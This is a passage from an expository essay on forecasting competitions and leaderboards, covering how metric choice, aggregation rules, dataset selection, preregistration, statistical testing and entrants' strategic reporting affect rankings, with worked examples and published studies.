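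Even a small change to a metric can change the winner. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, recalculated the rankings of competitions to outline organs and other structures in medical images. One common metric, the Hausdorff distance, measures the largest gap between the computed outline and the reference outline. A variant leaves out the largest 5% of gaps. In one competition, the algorithm that came last of ten on the original metric came first on the variant. An organiser who had announced only "Hausdorff distance" could have defended either ranking.

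### Declaring more than the name of the metric

Naming a metric also doesn't settle what it will score. Islam and Mohammed compared forecasting methods on data from a marketplace for technical repair work. The company's existing method took last year's figure and adjusted it for recent growth. On the total value of work in the market, it ranked second of 19, and no other method was significantly better. On the company's 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

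The two rankings used different error metrics, but the reversal remained when Islam and Mohammed scored the market total by the scaled RMSE they had used for customers, with the existing method moving up from second to first. Adding up many customers cancels out their ups and downs and leaves a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. An organiser who declared "scaled RMSE" without saying whether it applied to the total or to each customer could therefore still choose the winner.

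Organisers often leave such details out. Maier-Hein and colleagues examined 549 tasks from 150 biomedical competitions. The organisers reported the metric for 96% of the tasks but the method of calculating the ranking for only 36%, and they justified their choice of metric for 23%. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend publishing the complete design before a competition starts, using a list of 53 items.

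The organiser of a permanent leaderboard cannot fix the metric before every entry, because new systems keep joining. The organiser can still announce a change ahead of time and keep the old ranking available. When GIFT-Eval changed its default sort from CRPS to MASE, the change affected systems that developers had already submitted.

### Evidence from selective reporting

It is easier to measure how much people could gain by selecting a metric because of which method wins under it than to measure how often they do so, which would require knowing which metrics they considered and rejected. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measures the potential gain from selecting datasets. It ranks 13 forecasting methods by sMAPE on a collection of popular datasets and searches for the subsets that make each method look best.

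With four well-chosen datasets, about as many as most studies use, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could reach the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. These percentages describe what a determined author could achieve, not what authors usually do. But an author who can also choose the metric has more combinations to try.

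*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying time series, tests a deliberately silly "improvement" to a standard method, throwing away the first quarter of every series. This beat the original method on all 20 datasets picked for the purpose, although it was a bad idea on the archive as a whole. The paper points out that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results. The same is true of a metric. A dated public declaration also protects honest organisers, because they can prove that they did not choose the metric because of who it ranked first.

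### The parallel with clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, hospital admissions, blood pressure and quality of life. If the drug does nothing and the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Investigators therefore name a primary outcome in a public registry before they enrol patients, and they report the others as secondary outcomes. Leading medical journals have required registration for publication since 2005. Some investigators change the primary outcome anyway, but readers can detect the change by comparing the paper with the registry.

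The parallel with clinical trials supports fixing the metric early, but it doesn't support telling the entrants, because a forecasting team, unlike a drug, can adapt to what will be measured. Publishing the metric early is therefore more valuable for a leaderboard than for a trial, since entrants learn what to work on, but it is also riskier, since they may neglect whatever the metric doesn't measure.

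### Two preregistered comparisons

Nicolaysen's comparison of carbon-intensity forecasts in nine Nordic electricity zones followed the medical model closely. It tested three foundation models, Chronos-2 and two sizes of Mistral AI's Timestral, against two baselines, the statistical model SARIMA and gradient-boosted decision trees (GBM). Before making any foundation-model forecasts on these data, Nicolaysen recorded the design, loss, analysis code and decision rule with a timestamp anchored in the Bitcoin blockchain. The loss was MAPE over 96 hours, averaged over the zones.

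The main test used 361 starting days in 2025, but the models might have seen those data in training. A second test, the holdout, used 14 starting days in October 2026, after the release of all three models. Fourteen days can reveal only large differences. From the baselines' earlier scores, Nicolaysen calculated that the holdout would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.989 percentage points. The locked rule was to report any smaller observed difference as "not determined", whatever its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the two systems were equally accurate). The holdout results were:

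| Foundation model | Baseline | Difference in MAPE (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | SARIMA | −0.917 | 0.069 |
| Timestral-5M | GBM | −0.808 | 0.0002 |
| Timestral-209M | SARIMA | −1.326 | 0.002 |
| Timestral-209M | GBM | −1.218 | below 0.0001 |
| Chronos-2 | SARIMA | −0.838 | 0.081 |
| Chronos-2 | GBM | −0.729 | 0.0003 |

The foundation models had lower errors in all six comparisons, and four of the p-values were below the usual threshold of 0.05. Nicolaysen still reported all six as "not determined", as the rule required.

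The rule was probably too strict. Even if the scores had varied as much as Nicolaysen expected, a difference of about 2.1 points would have been significant. They varied much less, and the standard error of the difference between Timestral-209M and GBM was about 0.07 points, where the plan had assumed almost 1. Someone free to choose afterwards could have dropped the rule for defensible statistical reasons and announced four victories. A sceptic could have replied that 14 overlapping forecasts are too few for a reliable standard error. Fixing the rule in advance settled that argument, at the risk of ignoring a real advantage. On the 2025 data, differences of similar size, from 0.952 to 1.347 points, were all highly significant.

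Nicolaysen had also fixed in advance a test of the CRPS, to which the 2.989-point limit did not apply. All three foundation models beat SARIMA on this test, with p-values below 0.0001, although part of the gap may come from how Nicolaysen constructed SARIMA's quantiles. Nicolaysen would have reported a clear win using the CRPS alone and no verdict using MAPE alone. The plan had given each metric its own question, so the paper had to report both results.

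A plan locked in advance can still be flawed. Nicolaysen scored the foundation models' medians by MAPE, which generally favours lower forecasts. The plan also required the average to include a zone where carbon intensity stayed constant throughout the holdout, so nearly every system got a perfect score of zero.

A timestamp also proves only that the plan existed at a certain time, not that nobody had tried the models before. The outcomes in Nicolaysen's holdout had already occurred when the models forecast them. The evidence is stronger if the outcomes are still in the future. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, deposited their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts in their study of 13 independent teams, and told the teams the criteria in advance.

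They also combined the teams' forecasts in three ways. Their preregistered method was the median ensemble. These are the mean weighted interval scores one week ahead, where lower is better:

| Ensemble | Cases, Germany | Deaths, Germany | Cases, Poland | Deaths, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (preregistered) | 8,094 | 135 | 8,862 | 148 |
| Mean | 10,677 | 138 | 8,320 | 163 |
| Weighted by recent scores | 9,358 | 114 | 8,456 | 153 |

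Each of the three methods is the best in at least one column. Bracher and colleagues saw no clear order among them, but anyone promoting one method could have found a column to support it.

### Systems that can train on the metric

Gneiting and colleagues favour declaring a metric in advance, but they also raise the main objection to doing so, that only some entrants can train their models to optimize the metric. Developers of AI weather models can train them to minimize RMSE directly, whereas a physics-based model solves equations for the atmosphere and has no such training step.

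Training a model on the metric used for scoring can give it a large advantage. Suppose that, given everything known today, Friday's temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C. An AI model trained on squared error reports the mean of this distribution and has an RMSE of 2 °C. A perfect physics-based model, run once, produces one random draw from the same distribution. Its error is the difference between two independent draws, so its RMSE is √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 °C. This is 41% higher than the AI model's RMSE, although both forecasts are based on the same distribution.

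Keeping the metric secret would not remove this advantage. RMSE has long been the preferred measure in such comparisons, so AI developers would train on it anyway. If RMSE were announced as the metric, the team behind the physics-based model could average 50 runs. This would lower the model's RMSE to about 2.02 °C and close almost the whole gap, though it would take 50 times as much computing. The team could also correct the model's output statistically.

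The organiser can reduce the problem further by asking for distributions or, if entrants have only single numbers, by ranking those forecasts by potential CRPS. An organiser who uses potential CRPS should still announce it in advance. The weather case therefore affects which metric to declare, but gives no reason to delay declaring it.

The objection is stronger when the forecasts can't be adjusted to suit the declared metric. Benchmarks such as WeatherBench 2 take physics-based forecasts from an archive. The weather centre made them for its own users and did not tune them for the benchmark's metric. If the benchmark ranks these single runs by RMSE, the AI models have an advantage that announcing the metric early does not correct.

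### Users with different losses

A declared metric may also suit some users and fail others. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, criticise research on long-range forecasting for this reason. The field's standard tests use fixed datasets, horizons of 96 to 720 steps, and the MSE and MAE. These tests made results reproducible, but they also narrowed what counted as a successful forecast, and researchers increasingly designed models to do well on the leaderboard.

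Sometimes no single loss function is adequate. Ehm and colleagues mention national weather centres, whose forecasts serve many users, and cases where the costs of errors are unknown or confidential. An organiser can then declare one primary metric for the ranking and publish secondary metrics beside it. *What Broke & Why* says that a report with several metrics should give all of them for every method, so that nobody can compare one method's best metric with another's worst.

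Ehm and colleagues also developed a way to check all the consistent metrics for a functional at once. They proved that, under mild conditions, every metric consistent for the mean is a weighted mixture of simple ones, each tied to a threshold θ. For a point forecast x and an outcome y, the simple metric is |y − θ| if θ lies between x and y, and zero otherwise.

The simple score has an economic meaning. Suppose a contract pays one euro for every megawatt of the town's demand tomorrow evening and costs θ euros. A trader buys it if the forecast is above θ. If the forecast is 500 MW, the price is 510 euros and demand turns out to be 530 MW, the trader declines and misses a profit of 20 euros. At a price of 490 or 540 euros, the same forecast leads to the right decision and the trader loses nothing. The losses over all prices add up to half the squared error.

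A Murphy diagram plots the average of this loss against θ, with one curve for each system. If one curve is never above another, the first system is at least as good under every consistent metric, whatever price a user faces. For systems A and B from the three-evening example at the start, treated as forecasts of the mean, the diagram has these values:

| Price θ (euros) | Average loss, A | Average loss, B |
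|---|---|---|
| 489 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 495 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| 505 | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| 509 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 515 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 525 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The curves cross, so neither system is better at every price. B has the better RMSE because its advantage between 490 and 508 euros outweighs its losses elsewhere, but a trader who faces a price of 515 euros should prefer A. Someone who chose the metric after seeing these forecasts could make either system win, even if the organiser had already asked for the mean.

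Ehm and colleagues found both patterns in real forecasts. In surveys of US inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, professional forecasters did better at low thresholds and consumers at high ones, though the differences were not statistically significant at any threshold. When forecasting the probability of a recession in the current quarter, the professionals beat a statistical model based on interest rates at every threshold over 186 quarters, so the choice among proper scores could not have changed the winner.

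Murphy diagrams rarely produce a complete ranking. In an artificial example with ten forecasters and 21 yes/no events, one forecaster was at least as good as the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 pairs. The order of the other 42 pairs depended on the metric, so a leaderboard still needs a primary metric. The method also covers only single features of a distribution, such as its mean, a quantile or the probability of an event. Ehm and colleagues doubt that a similar set of simple scores exists for whole distributions, even when the outcome can take only three values. An organiser who ranks by CRPS can draw a Murphy diagram for the median or the 90% quantile, but the diagram cannot show whether a system would win under every proper score.

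## Whether one metric makes rankings stable

Stability is another reason to declare one metric, besides fairness. People who choose a system from a leaderboard want a ranking that will still hold next month. A ranking can change for four reasons: the organiser switches to another metric, the set of tasks changes, new outcomes arrive, or another entrant joins. Declaring the metric prevents only the first. How much the other three affect the ranking depends partly on the aggregation rule, which the organiser also has to choose.

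### Turning many scores into one

Each of the 21 models on fev-bench has 100 errors, one per task. The simplest way to combine them is to take their arithmetic mean. To stop the tasks with the largest errors from dominating the mean, organisers often divide each error by a baseline's error on the same task, but the arithmetic mean of these ratios can depend on which baseline they pick. Suppose one system has errors of 10 MW on one task and 40 MW on another, while a rival has errors of 20 MW on both. Against a baseline with errors of 10 and 40 MW, the system's mean ratio is 1 and the rival's is 1.25, so the system ranks first. Against a baseline with errors of 20 MW on both tasks, the system's mean ratio is 1.25 and the rival's is 1, so the rival ranks first.

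The geometric mean avoids this. It multiplies the R ratios and takes the R-th root, so a ratio of 2 on one task cancels a ratio of ½ on another, and the two systems tie against either baseline. The skill score on fev-bench is 1 minus this mean:

skill score = 1 − (∏ Eᵣ / Bᵣ)^(1/R)

Eᵣ is the model's error on task r and Bᵣ is the baseline's. Shchur and colleagues clip every ratio Eᵣ/Bᵣ to between 0.01 and 100, which limits the influence of any single extreme result.

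Average rank and win rate ignore the size of the errors. For the average rank, the organiser ranks the entrants on each task and averages each entrant's ranks. The win rate counts an entrant's wins over all tasks and opponents, with a tie as half a win. If all M entrants have a score on every task, then

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

and the two rules always give the same order. Shchur and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry ratings give this order too. These ratings, often called Elo scores, estimate each entrant's strength from its wins and losses.

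The skill score and the win rate can rank models differently. On the quantile loss, FlowState is fourth on fev-bench by win rate and sixth by skill score, while TabPFN-TS is sixth by win rate and fourth by skill score. This is probably because TabPFN-TS can use information known in advance, such as planned promotions, which most pretrained models ignore. Large gains on a minority of tasks help a skill score more than a win rate, and on the 42 tasks with side information that varies over time, using it raised TabPFN-TS's skill score from 34.1% to 42.5%.

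The live benchmark Impermanent has a larger reversal within a single metric. Garza and colleagues report both the median CRPS of each model, relative to a forecast of zero, and its mean rank on the CRPS:

| Model | Median CRPS | Place by median | Mean rank | Place by mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 2.15 | 2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| AutoETS | 2.23 | 3 | 5.9 | 6 |
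| AutoARIMA | 2.26 | 4 | 5.8 | 5 |
| TiRex | 2.27 | 5 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.34 | 6 | 4.3 | 4 |

On CRPS, two classical statistical methods beat TiRex and Chronos-2 by median but lose clearly to them by mean rank. On MASE, the choice between median and mean rank also changes the winner. TimesFM-2.5 has the lowest median, 0.609 against 0.757 for TiRex, but TiRex has the slightly better mean rank. An organiser who declared only "CRPS" or "MASE" could still choose between the median and mean-rank orders afterwards.

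### How a third entrant reorders the other two

Suppose two new entrants, A and B, compete on five tasks. A beats B on three of them, so A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Then C joins. It comes last on the three tasks that A won, and between B and A on the other two. With errors relative to a baseline, the results might be:

| Entrant | Error on tasks 1–3 | Error on tasks 4–5 | Average rank before C | Average rank after C | Skill score |
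|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 26% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 22% |
| C | 0.82 | 0.78 | | 2.6 | 20% |

B now leads, although the scores of A and B have not changed. C pushed A from second to third on two tasks and never finished ahead of B. A's win rate stays at 60%, while B's rises from 40% to 70%. An ordinary system can cause this change. Here C behaves like a slightly weaker version of B, with an error 0.02 higher on every task.

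When C joins, the skill scores of A and B do not change, because each depends only on the entrant's own errors and the baseline's. The head-to-head win rate between A and B also stays at 60% to 40%. But Shchur and colleagues' proof implies that Elo ratings fitted to these results by maximum likelihood would now put B ahead of A, although Wen and colleagues describe Elo ratings as robust to adding or removing individual models.

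Voting theory applies to this problem if tasks are treated as voters and entrants as candidates. Ranking by average rank is then the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival placed lower on a ballot. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, every rule for combining rankings has at least one of four defects. It sometimes fails to produce a complete and consistent order, overrides a unanimous preference, lets a third candidate affect the order of two others, or always copies a single voter's ranking. Head-to-head majorities, for example, don't depend on third candidates but can form a cycle. If the orders on three tasks are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

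Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to machine learning in a 2024 paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to irrelevant changes. This is a problem for organisers, who usually want varied tasks because one task would be enough if they all ranked the models the same way.

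Arrow's theorem does not apply to rules that average the errors, because they use more than the order of the systems on each task. With these rules, the organiser has to decide how a gain on one task compares with a loss on another. That seems worth accepting for a leaderboard that keeps adding new systems, and Shchur and colleagues give the win rate's dependence on the other entrants as one reason for publishing a skill score beside it.

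### Averaging metrics as well as tasks

Some leaderboards also average over metrics. An equal-weight average gives more influence to the metric on which the entrants' scores differ more. On fev-bench, CatBoost's skill score is 3.2 percentage points higher than that of the neural network TFT on MASE, but 9.2 points lower on the quantile loss. TFT therefore wins in a plain average of the two, and CatBoost would win only if MASE had more than 74% of the weight.

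Metrics can also overlap. At the 50% level, the doubled quantile loss is the absolute error of the median, so a CRPS estimated from nine quantiles includes the MAE with a weight of one ninth. If an organiser averages that CRPS with MASE, using the same scaling for both, and labels the result "half point accuracy, half probabilistic accuracy", few readers would guess that the median gets ½ + 1/18 = 5/9 of the total weight and each of the other eight quantiles gets 1/18.

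A composite also makes it less clear what entrants should report when they submit single-number forecasts. The sum of MAE and MAPE favored a 32-minute forecast of the power cut, which was best under neither metric alone. This is mostly not a problem when entrants submit distributions and the composite is a fixed weighted sum of proper scores. An honest distribution minimizes the expected value of every term, and so of the sum. The weights then affect only how the composite ranks imperfect forecasts.

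Composites based on wins lose further information. On LiveHouse-TS, a model that beats a rival on MSE and loses to it on CRPS gets half a point, as if the two had tied on both. Chronos-2 leads Wen and colleagues' overall ranking with a win rate of 0.671, followed by TiRex with 0.668 and TimesFM-2.5 with 0.609. But TimesFM-2.5 comes first on MSE alone, so someone who needs only point forecasts could not tell from the composite which model ranks best for that purpose.

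Composites can still be reasonable. An organiser whose users need both good point forecasts and good distributions may prefer one winner to two, and a composite with published weights is itself a single declared metric. However, a composite is unlikely to make the ranking much less noisy, because all its components use the same outcomes. If the chance errors of two equally noisy metrics have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the metrics reduces the noise by only 2.5%.

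### Testing a lead on one series

A leaderboard puts its entrants in order even if they are all equally good. The standard check for two systems on one series is the Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It takes the difference dₜ between the two systems' scores on each evening t and compares the mean difference d̄ over n evenings with its standard error:

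DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k evenings apart, and h is the forecast horizon in evenings. If the systems are equally good and n is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test works with any score, including the CRPS.

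The covariances are necessary because forecasts made several days ahead overlap. An unexpected cold spell causes errors in all the forecasts issued before the systems predicted it. Suppose the town compares two systems' forecasts, made two evenings ahead, over 100 evenings. The mean difference in CRPS is 1.3 MW, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 MW. If the differences were independent, DM would be 1.3 / 0.6 = 2.17, which is significant. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3, V rises from 36 to 57.6 and DM falls to 1.71, which is no longer significant.

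### Whether the CRPS is less noisy than its rivals

A metric with less noisy differences would need fewer evenings to identify the better system, which would be a strong argument for declaring it. A simple case allows an exact comparison. Two forecasters report distributions of the right shape and width, but one puts the centre too high by a small amount b. If f is the density of the outcomes, the expected difference in CRPS is approximately b²∫f(z)² dz and its standard deviation is b/√3. For squared error, the corresponding values are b² and 2bσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The number of independent evenings needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation divided by the expected difference. Relative to the CRPS, this gives:

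| Metric | Normal outcomes | Laplace outcomes (heavier tails) |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Absolute error | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Log score | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The log score needs fewer evenings than the CRPS in both columns, so the CRPS is not generally the least noisy metric. The CRPS is practically as efficient as squared error when outcomes are normal and clearly better when they have heavier tails. Detecting a slight error in the width of a normal forecast takes about 24% more evenings with the CRPS than with the log score, and squared error cannot detect it.

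This advantage of the log score depends on the forecast distributions having the right shape. When one meter fault dominated the average, the log score ranked the wrong forecaster first, while the CRPS did not. But Bolin and Wallin's simulation with changing volatility favoured the log score.

All these metrics need a lot of data to distinguish forecasters of similar skill. For the town, a bias of 6 MW is a fifth of a standard deviation, and the DM statistic would reach 1.96 on average after about 400 evenings with the CRPS and about 600 with absolute error.

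### Testing a lead across tasks

A lead on one series may not hold on others. Shchur and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to estimate how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 100 in fev-bench, so some appear several times and others not at all. They keep all the models' errors on each task together and recalculate the win rate and skill score for each pair of models. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If the interval for a model's win rate against a rival is entirely above 50%, the model would probably still lead on a different selection of similar tasks.

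Keeping each task's errors together matters because some tasks are much harder than others for every model. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents search documents for information that might improve a forecast. Across 279 tasks, the forecasting system MoiraiAgent had an average scaled CRPS of 0.357 without any documents and 0.322 with the findings of the best search agent, Codex. The standard errors were 0.030 and 0.032, so if the two averages were independent, the improvement of 0.035 would be smaller than its own standard error of 0.044. Tang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but a conventional test would support that at the 5% level only if the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least about 0.84 across tasks. That is possible, since the same system made both sets of forecasts, but readers cannot confirm it from the published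 standard errors alone.

On fev-bench, Chronos-2 has a statistically significant lead over every other model on the quantile loss. The difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 is not statistically significant, and Shchur and colleagues say that either could come second with different tasks or weights. The number of tasks limits how small a difference the benchmark can detect. With 100 independent tasks, the interval around a 50% win rate extends about 10 percentage points each way, so a model has to win about 60% of the tasks to show that it is better than its rival. With 20 tasks, it has to win about 72%.

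The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the tasks are not fully independent. Fev-bench includes data from the Texas grid operator ERCOT at four frequencies, and 15 of its tasks come from one collection of server-monitoring data. The problem may be greater on TIME, where Qiao and colleagues made 98 tasks from 50 datasets by using up to three horizons for many of them. An organiser could allow for this by resampling whole sources instead of single tasks.

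Shchur and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depends on the most common kinds of data. They recalculated it for 12 of the models with equal weight for each of seven domains, and again with equal weight for each of six frequency groups. The top four places by win rate were the same both times. Lower down, giving the frequency groups equal weight moved a statistical ensemble from below TFT to above it. Using fewer tasks changes the ranking more. By skill score on the quantile loss, TabPFN-TS is second on the 20-task version of the benchmark and fourth on all 100 tasks.

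New entrants can also affect which tasks are usable. A pretrained model may have seen some of the test data in training, which makes its scores on those tasks worthless. If the organiser drops the tasks only for that model, its average no longer covers the same tasks as everyone else's, and dropping them for all models shrinks the benchmark with each such entry. Shchur and colleagues instead replace the affected scores with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that had not trained on any of the tasks. They replace Moirai 2.0's scores on 28 of the 100 tasks this way. When they left Moirai 2.0 out and dropped the ten tasks that at least one other model had seen, the order of the remaining models did not change.

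### Rankings over time

A ranking can change as new outcomes arrive, even when the metric, tasks and entrants stay fixed. Wen and colleagues compared the CRPS ranking of eight pretrained models on LiveHouse-TS in June 2026 with their rankings on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, which use historical data. The rankings on the three static benchmarks were largely the same, with Chronos-2 first, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 next, and Chronos-Bolt and Sundial near the bottom. On the live data, Moirai 2.0 and Toto-1.0 were at the top, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were at the bottom.

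Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to how well models handle changing data, and note that Moirai 2.0 also had the most stable errors from one forecast to the next. But both findings rest on the June scores, which are probably not comparable between the two groups of models. In the ranking based on shared forecasts, Chronos-2 and TiRex lead on CRPS, much as they do on the static benchmarks.

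The weekly results give another reason to doubt the June comparison. Wen and colleagues also ranked all twelve models by CRPS in each of weeks 27 to 30 (29 June to 26 July in the standard calendar). The lead passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. The first three had ranked seventh, sixth and ninth in June. A fault in the June comparison would explain the change more simply than a dramatic improvement by all three models within weeks.

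Wen and colleagues infer from the changes of leader that no model can permanently dominate a live benchmark, which may be true, but four weeks of results can't establish it. If four models were equally good and each week were independent, the same model would lead in all four weeks only once in 64 cases. Chance alone would therefore produce frequent changes of leader among closely matched models, and Wen and colleagues give no confidence intervals that could distinguish chance from a real change in performance.

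A live leaderboard can reduce such changes by waiting for more evidence. On LiveHouse-TS, a comparison between two models counts only once they share at least 30 forecasts, from at least five datasets and spanning at least seven days. A new model has no official rank until it has three such comparisons, each with a different opponent. These thresholds exclude the results most likely to be due to chance, but seven days of weather or bitcoin prices may cover only one set of conditions. Similarly, Impermanent's first published ranking included hourly forecasts only from 8 to 12 February 2026, and Garza and colleagues expect its order to shift as more outcomes arrive. Averaging over a longer period makes the order steadier, but a model's improvement or decline then takes longer to show.

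## How entrants can exploit a known metric

The strongest argument against publishing a metric is that entrants will exploit it. A proper score removes one incentive to do so, because entrants get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. It does not prevent exploitation when a competition rewards rank instead of the score itself, as most do, or when it lets entrants try several versions of a system and keep the one that happened to score best, as many do.

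### A prize for coming first

Suppose the outcome y follows a standard normal distribution and an honest rival forecasts exactly that. An entrant submits a normal distribution with the right centre and standard deviation s. Its CRPS is

CRPS = y(2Φ(y/s) − 1) + 2sφ(y/s) − s/√π

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. When we differentiate with respect to s, the terms in y² cancel and leave

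dCRPS/ds = 2φ(y/s) − 1/√π

At s = 1 this is positive if φ(y) > 1/(2√π), which means |y| < √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83. A slightly smaller s lowers the score for any outcome in that range, which for the town is demand between 475 and 525 MW. The outcome falls there 59.5% of the time, so an entrant who slightly understates the spread beats an honest rival on most questions. The entrant's losses on the other questions are larger than these gains, and a distribution 10% too narrow has an expected CRPS about 0.3% worse than the honest one.

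Over many independent questions the losses catch up. These are the chances of beating the honest rival on total score:

| Questions | 1% too narrow | 10% too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 57% |
| 10 | 51% | 44% |
| 100 | 48% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 2% |

An entrant who copied the honest forecast would tie, and so would win 50% of the time if a coin toss broke ties. Over 100 questions, an entrant using the best choice of s wins only about 50.5% of the time, so this trick hardly matters on a leaderboard with many questions.

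Scoring over many questions protects less against gaming when entrants can see the standings. Suppose one evening remains, and an entrant with the same beliefs as the leader trails by 5 MW in total CRPS. If both forecast honestly, they get the same score that evening and the entrant certainly loses. If the entrant instead moves the centre of the forecast from 500 to 520 MW, that evening's expected CRPS rises from 16.9 to 20.6 MW, but the entrant wins if demand exceeds about 520 MW, which has a 26% chance.

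Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters of a yes/no event who care about beating each other as well as about their scores. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, so well-calibrated people can look overconfident. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best forecaster cannot win by reporting honestly. An event has a 50% chance of happening, and Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If Alice reported 0% or 100%, she would win half the time.

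Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a competition in 2017 to predict college basketball results. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, has described how he modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the forecast most likely to finish in the top five.

A clear leader has the opposite incentive. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove that the best forecaster may gain by moving towards weaker rivals, however many events there are. Suppose an expert knows which result is more likely in each of 50 events, and that the other result has a 40% chance, while the rivals report 50% every time. Under the Brier score, the expert wins if the share of events with the less likely result is below the midpoint between the expert's report and the rivals' 50%. The expert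 has a 77% chance of winning with an honest report of 40%, 84% with a report of 45%, and 90% with a report of 49%, though the two dishonest reports worsen the expert's expected score.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two closely matched forecasters stay nearly honest when they are unsure of each other's reports. They expect exaggeration to return with more than two good entrants, because each has to beat the best of the others. They conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins when there are enough events. If so, these distortions do less harm to an organiser who only wants to identify a good system than to one who wants to use the forecasts.

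### A lottery that makes honesty the best policy

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best way to win. They therefore let chance decide, with better odds for better scores. If R is a proper score scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with higher values better, entrant i among n wins with probability

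1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other entrants)

An entrant can influence only Rᵢ in this formula, so maximizing the chance of winning means maximizing the expected score, which an honest forecast does. With several events, the organiser can hold one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains strictly the best strategy if entrants regard the events as independent, and the chance that the most accurate entrant wins approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows.

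The lottery adds a great deal of luck. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning a single lottery can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 20 entrants has at most a 10% chance. The lottery also requires a bounded score, and the CRPS is bounded only if the organiser limits the range of outcomes. Suppose the town limits demand to between 300 and 800 MW and divides the CRPS by 500. The calibrated forecaster, with an expected CRPS of 16.9 MW, competes with a single rival who submits only the central value and has an expected CRPS of 23.9 MW. The better entrant wins each lottery with probability ½ + ½ × 7/500, or 50.7%. At that rate, the better entrant would need about 14,000 evenings, or 38 years, to have a 95% chance of winning overall, compared with fewer than ten evenings if the town compared total scores.

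Frongillo and colleagues show that, with n forecasters, the number of events these lotteries need grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for picking the highest total score when everyone is honest. Their alternative random rule also needs only about log n events, but it guarantees only approximately honest reports.

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used either approach. An important reason, they say, is that organisers dislike random winners. They attribute the bad incentives to noise in the outcomes, and propose scoring each entrant against the best combination of the other entrants' forecasts, chosen with hindsight. On real forecasting data, scores from this method predicted entrants' later performance better than ordinary scores did. They did not directly analyse the incentives of the full method, and it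 could penalise an entrant who is right about something the others all missed.

### Learning the test set from its scores

An entrant can also climb a leaderboard without forecasting better. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest with hidden yes/no answers. The attacker submits random sets of answers, keeps those that are more than half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each set kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random submissions, the final entry would get about 57% right on the leaderboard and 50% on new questions.

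Ordinary developers can do a milder version of this by accident. They change a setting, check the leaderboard, and keep the change if the score improves. Some of these improvements are real, but others just fit the noise in that test set.

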